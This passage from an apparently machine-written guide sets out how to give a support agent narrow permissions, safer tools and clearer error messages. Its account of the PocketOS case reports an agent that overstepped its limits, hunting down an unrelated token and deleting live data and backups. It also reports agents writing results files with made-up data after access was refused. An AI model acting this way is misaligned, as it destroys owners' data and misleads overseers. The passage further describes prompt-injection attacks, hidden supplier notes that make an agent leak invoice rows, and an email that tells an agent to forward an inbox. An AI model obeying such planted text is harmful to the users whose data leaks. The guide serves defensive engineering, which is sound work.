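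Stronger models are already available and will probably interpret ambiguous descriptions better, but they can't recover an effect that the description leaves out. Giving them the program code helps. Yao and colleagues gave two models the code behind each tool, used a third to settle disagreements, and compared the resulting labels with the judgement of two people. The labels agreed on whether a tool was destructive for 51 of the 56 tools the people felt sure about. The models labelled the other five destructive, while the people considered them reversible or harmless. The sample is small, but mistakes in that direction only cause the shop some unnecessary questions. It makes sense for a model to draft the grades from the code and for an engineer to check every tool that the model grades as harmless.

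### One name for many actions

Some tools can't have a single correct grade. For example, MCP's specification includes a tool called "execute_sql", which takes any query written in SQL, the standard language for databases. Depending on the query the model supplies, the tool can look up one order or delete every customer's record. A shell can do even more, because it runs any command the computer's account permits. Yan's classifier looked only at a tool's general description, so it could not have distinguished between these queries.

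Deleting records that match a filter can be a small change, but the same command without the filter can empty the table. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) therefore assigns risk to the call, meaning the tool together with its inputs. The Model Context Protocol's tool labels don't vary with the inputs. Its *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up a group in April 2026 to review the labels, lists labels that change from call to call as an open question.

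Grading an action by its inputs is easy when the input is an amount or a list of tickets, as in Pan and Hou's formula, but much harder when it is a page of SQL. The shop can replace the general SQL tool with narrow ones, such as "look up one order". If it must keep the general tool, the cautious choice is to grade it by the worst thing its credential allows.

In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) recommend grading actions by reversibility and impact. They warn that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones become a burden to maintain.

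### Harmless steps that add up

Grading every call correctly can still miss a harmful sequence of calls. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv", which it then asks to send to the auditor. The agent has permission to use the email tool, the user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. To see the violation, a reviewer has to know where the file's contents came from.

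Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, as opposed to a local violation, which a reviewer can recognise from the call itself. Their remedy is software that records which data each file came from, so that a new file inherits the restrictions on its sources.

Even without an attacker, an agent can do damage through a combination of actions that would each be allowed alone. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent with a travel budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Each booking is within the budget, but the total is €1,600. Pan and Hou's formula has the same weakness because it scores calls one at a time. A call that closes 12 tickets waits for approval, but one that closes five scores only 1 and runs, so the agent could close all 600 tickets in 120 calls without anyone's approval.

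The developer Simon Willison names three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: reading private information, reading text from strangers, and sending messages out. The support agent has all three, since it reads customer records, reads tickets that anyone can write, and sends email. Reading tickets is therefore riskier for this agent than for one that can't send anything.

Restricting the agent to the email address on file for each customer doesn't solve this if the agent can also edit that address. A fraudster can write in as a customer, ask for a new email address and then request a copy of the account details. With a base level of 1 for both tools, Pan and Hou's formula gives the change of address a 0 and the email a 1, so both would run. The shop needs to list this combination as a separate entry and grade it by where the account details end up.

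## Giving the agent its own identity and narrow permissions

Grading deletion as dangerous will not stop the shop's agent if it has a credential that can delete every customer record. The shop therefore has to control which credentials the agent can get and what each one permits. In April 2026, a coding agent found a credential that nobody had meant it to use and deleted a company's live data.

### The PocketOS deletion

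PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customers. On Friday 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its software. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent ran into a mismatched credential and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It searched for an API token, a credential for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. With one request, it deleted the volume that held the live database and its backups.

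Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He and Railway agree that it could do far more, but disagree about why. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource, which made every token "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists tokens that cover only one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Railway concedes that its process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

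Both accounts are partly right. A token limited to the staging environment would have protected the live database. But Crane needed a token for managing domains. Railway's list of account, workspace and project tokens distinguishes them by where they apply and doesn't mention limits on which operations they allow. A token created to manage the live project's domains might therefore still have been able to delete its data.

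Reports also differ about the damage. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated record, describes a 30-hour outage, but Crane wrote in his post that he had waited 30 hours for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and its customers were working with large gaps in their records. Techzine reported that the company could not fully recover the missing months, but Railway did recover them from its separate disaster backups. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday, and that it took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive made contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data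 as restored "apparently in full". PocketOS was therefore without its recent data for about two days and probably lost none of it permanently.

Crane mostly blamed Cursor and Railway, but PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) quotes a later admission: "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token, and an old part of the API that lacked the usual 48-hour delay before a deletion. Railway has since added the delay. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but a token that worked only in staging would have made that guess correct.

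### Three ways to lend authority

The shop can let the agent log in as a clerk, share a service account (an account for programs) with the shop's other software, or act on behalf of a named person under its own identity.

| | A clerk's login | A shared service account | Its own identity, acting for a named clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Everything the clerk can | Everything that any program on the account needs | Only what both the clerk and the agent may do |
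| Name in the records | The clerk | The account | The agent and the clerk |
| Effect of switching it off | Locks out the clerk | Stops every program on the account | Stops only the agent |

A borrowed login is the quickest to set up, and a service account is the usual choice for older kinds of automation. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) describes a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent an existing service account to meet a tight deadline. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has placed orders beyond its authority and changed suppliers' bank details, and nobody can easily reconstruct why. A traditional program with the same account would have run only the steps its developers wrote, but an agent chooses its own steps, so it may use any permission the account has. Microsoft adds that agents often work across several systems in one task, which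 can make a single wrong permission more damaging than on a traditional service account.

The agent's own identity can also fail to reach the database it acts on. Under the Model Context Protocol, the server usually holds the credentials for the database behind it. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) points out that the database then receives every operation from the server alone. If the shop's server uses one powerful credential for all callers, the database can't distinguish the support agent from a manager. The server has to check who is calling or pass the caller's identity to the database.

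### How a delegated token works

OAuth is the most common standard for letting a program act for a person. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that the program can use the person's account without ever learning the password. It receives an access token instead, along with a list of OAuth scopes, which are named permissions such as "read orders". At the shop, the process could run like this:

1. The shop registers the agent with its authorization server, the service that issues tokens, and sets the most that the agent may ever request.
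2. The clerk responsible for the ticket queue logs in through a browser, sees which permissions the agent is requesting, and agrees.
3. The authorization server issues an access token. Many systems use a signed piece of text that names the clerk, lists the scopes and gives an expiry time.
4. Before contacting the payment service, the harness sends this token back to the authorization server together with proof of the agent's identity. It receives a narrower token that works only at the payment service, and that names the clerk as the user and the agent as the one acting. This step is called token exchange.
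5. The payment service checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the token includes the scope for refunds. If anything is missing, it refuses the request.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes sample code for the last check. In its example, a reporting agent can read data and run analyses, while only a human administrator can change the configuration.

The agent should never gain rights by working for a powerful person, and the clerk should never gain rights by working through a powerful agent. The rule that prevents both is an intersection:

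effective rights = what the clerk may do ∩ what the agent may do

Suppose the clerk may refund up to $500, change addresses and merge accounts, but not send emails. The agent may refund up to $100, change addresses and send emails. When acting for that clerk, the agent can only refund up to $100 and change addresses. The shop's software has to enforce these limits, because a scope for refunds shows only that the clerk agreed to let the agent issue them, not that the clerk had the right to issue them.

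Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, adds a limit for the current task. The agent can act only within both its own permissions and the task's limit, and a person's approval can't create a permission that the agent lacks. Zhang's tests recorded no unauthorized effects and no wrongful refusals, each out of 119, but Zhang designed the tests along with the system and doesn't present the figures as rates for agents in general. At the shop, the ticket is the natural task limit, so the agent would have only the permissions it needs for one customer at a time.

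### A ticket that asks for someone else's data

Customer 123 writes: "My sister's order went missing too. Her account is 132. Please send me her address so I can check it." The customer has no right to see account 132, but the agent does because it has to help every customer who writes in. The database would accept the agent's lookup as a valid request from an authorized program, and the agent could then email the address to customer 123.

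Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. A program with authority (the deputy) uses it for somebody who lacks it, because the program doesn't track whose authority it is using. The customer doesn't need to steal a password or hide instructions, and may even be asking in good faith.

OAuth scopes alone don't narrow an agent's permissions enough. *Beyond OAuth* explains that a scope permits a kind of operation, such as starting a transfer, without fixing details such as the recipient. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined common agent frameworks and found the same gap. Developers can choose which tools an agent has, but by default the frameworks don't check whether a particular call with particular inputs is allowed.

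Pan and Hou check permission to use a tool separately from permission to access a record. Their system first looks up in a table whether the agent's role is allowed to use the tool. It then checks whether the record falls within the caller's part of the business, which is defined by company, brand, store and individual user. Both checks run before the risk formula, so a call that fails either one never reaches an approver, and no risk score or approval can give the caller access to another company's data.

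For a ticket from customer 123, the shop's two checks would give these results:

| Requested call | May the agent use this tool? | Does the record belong to customer 123? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order 5521, which customer 123 placed | Yes | Yes | Runs |
| Look up the address on account 132 | Yes | No | Refused |
| Replace the address on account 132 | Yes | No | Refused |
| Refund $40 on order 5521 | Yes | Yes | Runs |
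| Delete account 123 | No | Yes | Refused |
| Export the customer list | No | No | Refused |

The check by record also catches a typo that would otherwise put the new address into account 132. Acting on the wrong target was the most common cause of real harm in the ROGUE-AI catalogue, so this is probably the most valuable check for the shop.

Limiting the agent to one customer's records works only if the customer number comes from a reliable source. If the model takes the number from the ticket, a customer can type someone else's number and reach that person's records. The harness should instead take the number from the account the customer was logged into when writing the ticket, and attach it to every tool call. Searches need the same filter. Pan and Hou apply theirs during the database query, so a store manager who searches for tickets receives only those from the manager's own stores,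 and the model never sees the rest.

A fraudster who has taken over account 123, or persuaded the agent to change the account's email address, still passes both checks because every call is for the right record.

### Keeping stronger credentials out of reach

These checks apply only to calls that pass through the tools. PocketOS's agent bypassed them by finding a token on a disk and calling Railway's API directly.

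Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential that isn't in its context, however cleverly it reasons. "Context" has to include everything the agent can open, since PocketOS's token was in a file and the agent went looking for it. The shop should keep the payment service's master key in a separate store that only the harness can read, and run the agent on a machine or under an account that can't access old configuration files. Engineers can check this setup by logging in with the agent's account and searching for keys.

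Short-lived credentials reduce the danger from any that the search misses. Railway describes PocketOS's token as long-lived. One that lasted an hour would probably have expired before the agent found it. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between granting the right permission for each call and removing permissions once the agent has finished with them. A system can do the first well and still accumulate unused access. The shop could issue a ten-minute token for each ticket. The token would still need a narrow scope, because ten minutes is long enough for a mistake that takes nine seconds.

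Services also have to protect tokens from theft and be able to cancel them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) finalized guidelines on this in September. They cover how services issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026).

A test environment needs its own credentials as well as its own data. Replit's agent destroyed live records because testing and live use shared a database. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but the agent could reach a token with access to both. Abdelwahab observes that people know "production" and "staging" mean different things even when an API treats them alike, but agents often don't. For the shop, a test environment would contain invented customers, a payment service that moves no money and an email system that delivers nothing. No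 credential stored there should work on the live systems. Engineers can then let the agent make mistakes freely there.

PocketOS had also given its agent safety rules. Afterwards the agent quoted a rule against destructive commands and said it had broken it. Crane concluded that such prompts "are advisory, not enforcing", and the evidence supports him. A prompt changes how likely the model is to request a deletion, but the service will refuse the request if the agent lacks permission. Instructions are still worth writing because they prevent many pointless attempts, but the shop shouldn't treat them as limits on the agent's permissions.

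### Permissions written for each task

Writing exact permissions for every task by hand would take too long, so several research groups generate them automatically. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rules about which tools an agent may call and with which inputs. Ordinary software then checks each call against the rules and blocks any call they don't cover.

The rules change as the agent learns more. In one example, a user asks the agent to follow a to-do list in an email, which says to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. Once the agent finds the account name, "alice", the model narrows the rule so that messages can go only to alice. Another email contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if that instruction leads the model to propose a new rule, an SMT solver, a program that checks logical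 constraints, determines that the rule would allow something previously forbidden. Such a change needs approval, while changes that only remove permissions take effect at once.

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second test, ASB, it cut them from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents still completed about as many of their legitimate tasks. In these tests, the system was deliberately set to accept every request for wider permissions. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, and only 6% of rule changes needed a decision. The main tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With Claude Sonnet 4, a somewhat newer model, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it. Better models thus reduce the number of successful attacks, but at least in this test the rules still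 stopped most of the rest.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) chooses an agent's permissions with a standard optimization method instead of a language model. It starts from the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail and Slack already publish, treats a scope that covers more tools as broader, and finds the smallest set of scopes that covers the agent's plan. Commercial language models given the same job found the smallest set in 70% to 83% of cases, and open models in 20% to 34%. The method also found six real connectors between assistants and other services that had more access than they needed. Zhu and colleagues tested it on requests written by a language model, since real ones were hard to obtain. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that they don't discuss whether there is always a single smallest set. MiniScope also can't grant permissions narrower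 than the published scopes, so it wouldn't stop the support agent, if it had permission to read customers, from opening account 132.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) restricts the MCP servers themselves. Many of these servers run with all of the user's privileges, so a faulty or malicious one can read any file the user can. AgentBound gives each server a list of the files, network addresses and secrets it may use, much as a phone does for an app, and blocks everything else. The group collected 296 popular servers, generated lists from their source code and sent 96 of the lists to the servers' developers. Those who replied judged 80.9% of the lists correct without changes. Enforcement added 0.6 milliseconds on average. A similar limit on PocketOS's coding agent would have stopped it from reading the file that contained the token.

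Deriving permissions from the user's request is risky for a support agent because the request may be dishonest, a problem these studies largely avoid. MiniScope trusts the user's instructions, and Progent assumes the request is honest. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) does more to keep out misleading text. The model that writes its permissions sees only the agent's general instructions, the user's goal and the full list of tools, and nothing the agent has read since. But at the shop, the goal arrives in a ticket that anyone can write. A model that generates permissions from "please send me my sister's address" may well grant access to the sister's account. It would be safer for the shop to write a few fixed sets of permissions, such as one for refunds and one for changes of address, and let the ticket determine only which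 set applies. The check by record should stay in place whichever set the model selects.

AgentDojo and ASB measure deliberate attacks, but most of the recorded harm in real use involved no attacker. Rules that fix an input, such as the recipient of a message, should also prevent mistakes, but neither benchmark measures how many.

### Official guidance

Governments and standards bodies have mostly chosen to adapt existing identity standards to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) sets out plans for a NIST project on agents inside companies. The draft proposes linking each agent to specific users and recording the agent's actions under its own identity. Besides OAuth, it lists OpenID Connect, the OpenID Foundation's standard for confirming who a user is, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs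 identities that other software can verify. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

In the draft, NIST asked the public how to establish least privilege, meaning the smallest set of permissions that a task requires, when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In November the demonstration project was still at the planning stage, so organizations do not yet have a finished official guide to copy. NIST staff have started a series of posts on the subject. Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) opened the series in August, and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October.

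The Model Context Protocol is further along, with authorization rules that follow the draft of OAuth 2.1, the next version of the standard. *Incomparable Minima* reports that the protocol recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when the agent needs them. Servers must also recognise that a broad scope includes narrower ones, so that an agent with permission to manage orders doesn't have to request permission to read them. But the protocol doesn't specify which records a caller may access, so a server can follow it and still disclose a record the caller shouldn't see, such as the sister's address.

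### When permissions are too narrow

Every missing permission stops some legitimate work. A customer may write from a second email address or ask about a gift that somebody else ordered, and the check by record will block both requests. If this happens to one ticket in twenty, 30 tickets a day go back to the clerks, which takes five hours of work at ten minutes each.

Automatic methods make these mistakes too. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes a study in which leading models left out permissions a task required and granted sensitive ones it didn't. Making such a model stricter or more lenient overall would fix one kind of error and worsen the other. Shi and colleagues found a similar problem with a simpler defence that removed whole tools before the agent began. The agent completed fewer tasks than it did with Progent, and more attacks succeeded, because the defence either blocked a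 tool entirely or allowed every use of it.

Asking a person for each missing permission places a burden on them. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that the rate of confirmation requests ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends judging a permission system by its wrongful refusals, its delays and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks it stops.

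If the agent's calls are refused too often, a busy engineer will eventually give it a credential that always works. Bradshaw's imaginary company did this to meet a deadline, and Railway admits that its "path of least resistance" led PocketOS to a token with too much access. The shop can make this shortcut less tempting by sending each refused call to a clerk who can finish the job under their own login, and by reviewing the refusals every week. If many of them concern gifts, engineers can add a rule that lets the agent tell a gift's recipient when the parcel will arrive, without opening the rest of the buyer's account.

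## Building tools that check requests and explain errors

Narrow permissions keep the shop's agent within one customer's records, but the agent can still refund the wrong order or send a parcel to the wrong store. The tool that carries out the change is the next place to catch such a mistake. A tool's contract specifies its inputs, effects and errors, what happens when a call is repeated, and how the caller can check the outcome. Developers wrote most existing contracts for software used by a person.

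According to Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, a common error is building tools that merely wrap an existing API. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a study of 116 official MCP servers in which 92% did this.

### Five assumptions about the caller

Pan and Hou list five assumptions that ordinary business interfaces make about whoever uses them:

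| Assumption | Why it works for a clerk | Why it fails for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The caller knows the exact identifier | The clerk picks a store from a menu, and the page fills in its number | The agent has only the customer's words and may invent a number |
| The response is for display | The clerk sees the store's name and street | The agent gets raw data, with no sign of how certain the match is or what it could do next |
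| One request is enough | The clerk looks at the next page and sees whether the change is right | The agent needs several rounds of searching, acting and checking |
| The user's permissions are enough | The clerk's login fits the clerk's job | The agent also needs limits of its own |
| A status code explains an error | A developer knows what "400 Bad Request" means and investigates | The agent needs the cause, the alternatives and a next step it can take |

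Giving the agent its own identity takes care of permissions. The tool's author has to deal with the other four.

### One change, step by step

Suppose the shop also has stores where customers can collect parcels. A customer writes, "Please send order 5608 to the downtown branch instead", and two of the stores are downtown. A well-built tool for changing the destination would work like this:

1. Validate the input. The tool checks that the call contains an order number and a store, and that the order exists and belongs to this customer.
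2. Resolve the name. The tool searches the list of stores for "downtown branch" and finds two. In Pan and Hou's version of this example, their match scores are 0.85 and 0.72. The tool returns both, with their streets, and the agent has to choose one or ask the customer.
3. Check that the order has not changed since the agent read it. If the parcel has left the warehouse in the meantime, the tool stops here.
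4. Preview the change. The tool replies that order 5608 would go to the Mill Street store, with no home delivery, and changes nothing yet.
5. Carry out the change, once the agent has confirmed the preview. The tool repeats the check from step 3 as it writes, because the parcel may have left during the preview.
6. Read the order back and compare it with what the customer asked for.

When the tool resolves names, it matches them with a database search instead of relying on the model, and the search can only return stores that exist. The same idea helps with other identifiers. Anthropic found that replacing long random codes with readable names made Claude hallucinate less when retrieving records.

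Checking that a store exists doesn't ensure that it's the right one. In Pan and Hou's example, the agent picks the higher-scoring store "based on context", but a match score measures how well the words fit, and "downtown branch" fits both stores. If the tool chose automatically whenever the best score passed 0.8, nobody would find out that there was a second candidate. It would be safer to also require a clear gap between the two best scores. When the ticket doesn't show which store the customer means, the agent should ask, because an extra email is less trouble for the customer than a trip to the wrong store.

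Previews and read-backs both show the agent the effect of its action, which it often fails to notice otherwise. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. The researchers then built a file system that holds back an agent's changes and shows the agent what each command did. In 8 of 11 tasks with a hidden destructive side effect, the agents noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the agent mistook the damage for part of the task, but the changes were still on hold, so a user could have rejected them.

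A check that reads a record back after a change has to compare it with the customer's message. If the agent writes an address meant for account 123 into account 132, the address in account 132 will match the one in the agent's tool call, so comparing those two would not catch the mistake.

All this takes extra work, and Pan and Hou don't require it for every tool. Of their 85 tools, 25 offer a preview and 13 verify the result. Most of their lookup tools only search.

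### When the record changes after the agent reads it

Databases commonly detect a change with a version number, a counter that goes up whenever somebody changes the record. If the agent read order 5608 at version 17, the rule is:

write only if the current version = 17

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) applies this rule to agents that edit the same files. When the system rejects a write, it returns the current content and a list of what changed since the agent's last read, so the agent can revise its plan without rereading everything.

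Version checks matter most when an action has to wait. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a demonstration in which one agent session queued a write for approval and another changed the same file before the approval came. The software rechecked the writer, location, and permission, but not the file's version, so it overwrote the newer content. The researchers set up this single run to produce the fault, so it shows only that the fault is possible. At the shop, an address change could wait overnight for approval while the customer phones a clerk with a correction. Without a version check, the approved change would overwrite the correction in the morning.

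Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested several designs for such a check on 16 computer-system operations, such as deleting a file or granting a role. They deliberately changed the record between the agent's read and its write, so their results compare the designs but don't measure how often such collisions happen in practice.

The results favour making the comparison part of the write. When the tool checked the record and then wrote to it in a separate step, a change forced between the two steps led to unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as writing with no check.

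The software should also record the version number, because models sometimes copy it wrongly. In one test, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write when the check used the number in the model's request, and none did when it used the number the software had recorded at the time of the read. The models were small, and most of the errors came from Phi-4-mini, which miscopied the number in 43.7% of its requests. Larger models will copy more reliably, but the shop gains nothing by depending on them for this.

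A version check also stops harmless work. The number on order 5608 goes up when the parcel leaves the warehouse, but also when somebody adds a note about gift wrapping. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a version check blocked the agent's write in 80% of the cases where the other change was harmless. They compared it with a rule that states the conditions that make the action safe. For the parcel, such a rule could be:

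write only if the order has not left the warehouse and still belongs to this customer

Rules of this kind blocked no harmless cases and let through no unsafe writes under the conditions they covered, but they failed against all five extra hazards that they did not cover. The shop could use stated conditions for orders, which change often and for well-understood reasons, and version checks for records that rarely change, such as a customer's email address.

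### What an error should tell the agent

An error message can help only if it reaches the model. Model Context Protocol's *Errors* distinguishes tool errors, which the model reads, from protocol errors, which it never sees. In *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors*, the developer fredericbarthelet (2025) described a server that reported bad inputs as protocol errors. When asked to book a flight, the coding agent Cursor would send a date in the past and then repeat the same call three times, because it wasn't told what was wrong. The developer proposed replacing the server's error, "Invalid params", with a tool error that said "Dates must be in the future. Current date is 08/08/2025". The protocol has since adopted the change to tool errors.

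The agent also has to know what to do next, and that depends on the failure:

| What happened | Example at the shop | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The input is wrong | A refund of $400 on a $40 order | Correct the input and call again |
| The service is briefly unavailable and has changed nothing | The payment service is receiving too many requests | Wait, then repeat the same call |
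| The agent cannot fix the problem | The order belongs to another customer | Stop and report it |
| No answer came back after a write | The payment service timed out | Treat the outcome as unknown and check it |

In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) use a similar scheme, but their last category is for errors whose remedy depends on context, such as a missing file. They warn that a write that times out may still have succeeded, and say a tool should advise the agent to retry only when repeating the action is safe.

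The tool's author is best placed to label the failure. Woo and colleagues built software that predicts the type of error from its text and adds a sentence of advice for the model. On ToolMaze, a set of tasks with deliberate tool failures, the software gave the right advice for only 29.8% of the explicit errors and no advice for most of the rest. Success on those tasks still rose by 14.2 percentage points for small open models and 10.5 points for larger ones. A program given the exact fault each time raised success by a further 17 to 19 points, but it also presented its advice differently, which may explain part of the gap.

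In another test, a data service refused a coding agent access. With the added advice, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent reported the problem in only 50% to 67% of runs, depending on the model. In 33% to 50% of runs, it wrote a results file anyway, with data it must have made up. The test covered only six tasks and two open models, but the shop would have a serious problem if an agent invented a refund confirmation.

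Suppose the agent tries to redirect order 5608 just after the parcel has left. A typical business interface might return:

> 409 Conflict

A better message would be:

> Your request changed nothing. Order 5608 left the warehouse at 14:10, after you last read it, and the shop can't redirect a parcel in transit. You can call reply_to_customer to explain, or hand_to_clerk if the customer still needs the parcel redirected.

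The better message makes clear whether anything changed, gives a fact the agent could not have known, and names tools the agent has. Xu and Wu's experiment shows how much naming available tools can matter. They replayed 168 tasks up to a chosen tool call, made that call fail, and gave five OpenAI models different error messages from the same starting point. The models could act only through the task's tools.

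When the service reported a rate limit and added "Wait before retrying.", a message that GitHub's server uses, the agents recovered in 6% of trials. When the message named the call to repeat, they recovered in 88%. The test did not enforce a wait, so a repeated call succeeded immediately. A real service might reject an immediate retry, and the harness would then have to time the retry for an agent that has no clock.

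When a login had expired, agents recovered in 82% of trials if the error message stated only the cause. Adding a command for the user to run in a terminal, which the agents didn't have, cut recovery to 45%. Naming the login tool instead of the command raised it to 84%, about the same as stating only the cause, so the improvement came mainly from leaving out a step the agent couldn't take. Recovery fell most for GPT-6 Astra, the most capable of the five models, from 75% with the cause alone to 6% with the terminal command. It often left the repair to the user although it had the login tool. More capable models may therefore need more careful error messages, at least when they follow written instructions more literally.

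When the fault was visible in the agent's own call, such as a missing field, the wording of the error message barely mattered. The models usually fixed the call even when the message was just "Operation failed." Error messages should therefore focus on information the call doesn't show, such as the current date or the shop's refund limit.

Xu and Wu also examined 3,001 error messages in 150 widely used MCP servers. Of the 67 suggestions for fixing a login problem, 62 were to run a command, edit a configuration or open a web page. The shop can rewrite the messages of its own tools. For other companies' servers, its harness can use a small model to delete unsuitable suggestions before the agent reads them. In the expired-login test, this raised recovery from 45% to 82%. The harness should leave suggestions in rate-limit errors, where the agents needed them.

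An agent that readily follows a tool's suggestions may also follow suggestions in a ticket. The tool's messages should therefore come from the shop's own code and never include text that a customer wrote.

### Fifty tasks with ordinary and redesigned tools

Pan and Hou tested their whole design on 50 tasks from their work-order system. The same model, MiniMax-M2.7, did each task once with ordinary interfaces and once with the redesigned tools. The ordinary interfaces came with full documentation and worked examples of how to look up identifiers and retry after errors. Two people judged whether each task had succeeded.

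| | Ordinary interfaces | Redesigned tools |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 32 of 50 (64%) | 44 of 50 (88%) |
| Wrong-identifier errors | 14 | 2 |
| Errors the agent recovered from | 2 of 16 | 8 of 11 |
| Tasks that needed a person's help | 11 | 3 |
| Average calls per task | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Average time per task | 3.1 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| Average tokens (units of text) per task | 1,840 | 2,520 |

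The redesigned tools led to 12 more completed tasks and 12 fewer wrong-identifier errors. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that resolving names accounted for much of the gain. The experiment can't confirm this, because Pan and Hou changed the search, the previews, the error messages and the format of every response at once. It also doesn't show which improvement a shop should choose if it can make only one.

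The result is also limited because the designers tested their own system, at one company, with one model that they describe as mid-tier. As they argue, a stronger model would still have to turn a customer's words into an exact identifier, but it would probably make fewer mistakes with the ordinary interfaces and so gain less from the new ones. Two wrong identifiers in 50 tasks would still be too many for the shop, because at that rate its 600 daily tickets would produce 24 errors a day.

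The extra 1.5 seconds hardly matter for a support ticket. The paper is inconsistent about token use. A separate analysis lists 680 tokens per task as a saving, but the experiment's averages show the redesigned tools using 680 more. The measured averages are the better guide, and they show a 37% increase.

### Warnings attached to a tool's output

A call can be valid, permitted and aimed at the right record and still do harm because the agent doesn't understand something about its surroundings. Wang and colleagues used their offline reconstructions of real incidents to test whether a warning helps. For each of the five models, they reran the 7 to 11 reconstructions in which that model had most reliably caused harm, changing one thing at a time.

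| What the researchers changed | Sessions with harm, by model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85–98% |
| Added a neutral note after each tool output | 83–98% |
| Added a note that stated the hazard | 58–82% |
| Added a note that stated the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at most 62% for the others |
| Repeated the relevant rule in the user's message | 67–80% |
| Provided a safe method without mentioning it in the task | 67–100% |
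| Named the safe method in the task | 17–60% |

In the Replit reconstruction, the full warning stated that the tests would delete the live database. The neutral note was just as long, so length alone doesn't explain the improvement. The other rows are harder to compare exactly, because only some of the reconstructions contained a rule to repeat or a safe method to name. Still, repeating "make no changes" helped much less than explaining what the next step would destroy, probably because an agent that sees running the tests as harmless doesn't apply the rule to it.

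Warnings worked better for some models than for others. Wang and colleagues also returned to the first harmful step of 208 sessions and let the same model choose again under different conditions. In 42 sessions, the agent had already seen the hazard, and even a warning just before the step did not halve the harm. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 37 of the 42. A warning therefore can't replace a check that refuses the call. Because every session contained a real hazard, the experiment can't show how often a permanent warning would deter an agent from safe work.

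A tool's author has to know about a hazard before writing such a warning. Wang and colleagues knew the hazards because each incident had already happened. SaaStr could not have asked for a warning about its shared database because it didn't know the database was shared. An author who knows about a hazard can often remove it instead, as Replit did by separating the databases. Warnings are most useful for hazards the author can't remove, or for actions that are right in some cases and harmful in others.

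If the shop's "address" field turns out to hold the billing address, engineers who control the database can rename it. If another company supplies the database, the engineers can have the tool add a note whenever the agent reads the field: "This address is for invoices. Changing it will not change where parcels are sent." The engineers may not think of this until a parcel has gone astray, so when a clerk reverses one of the agent's changes, somebody should find out what the agent misunderstood and add a check or a warning to the tool.

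## Retrying a failed action without doing it twice

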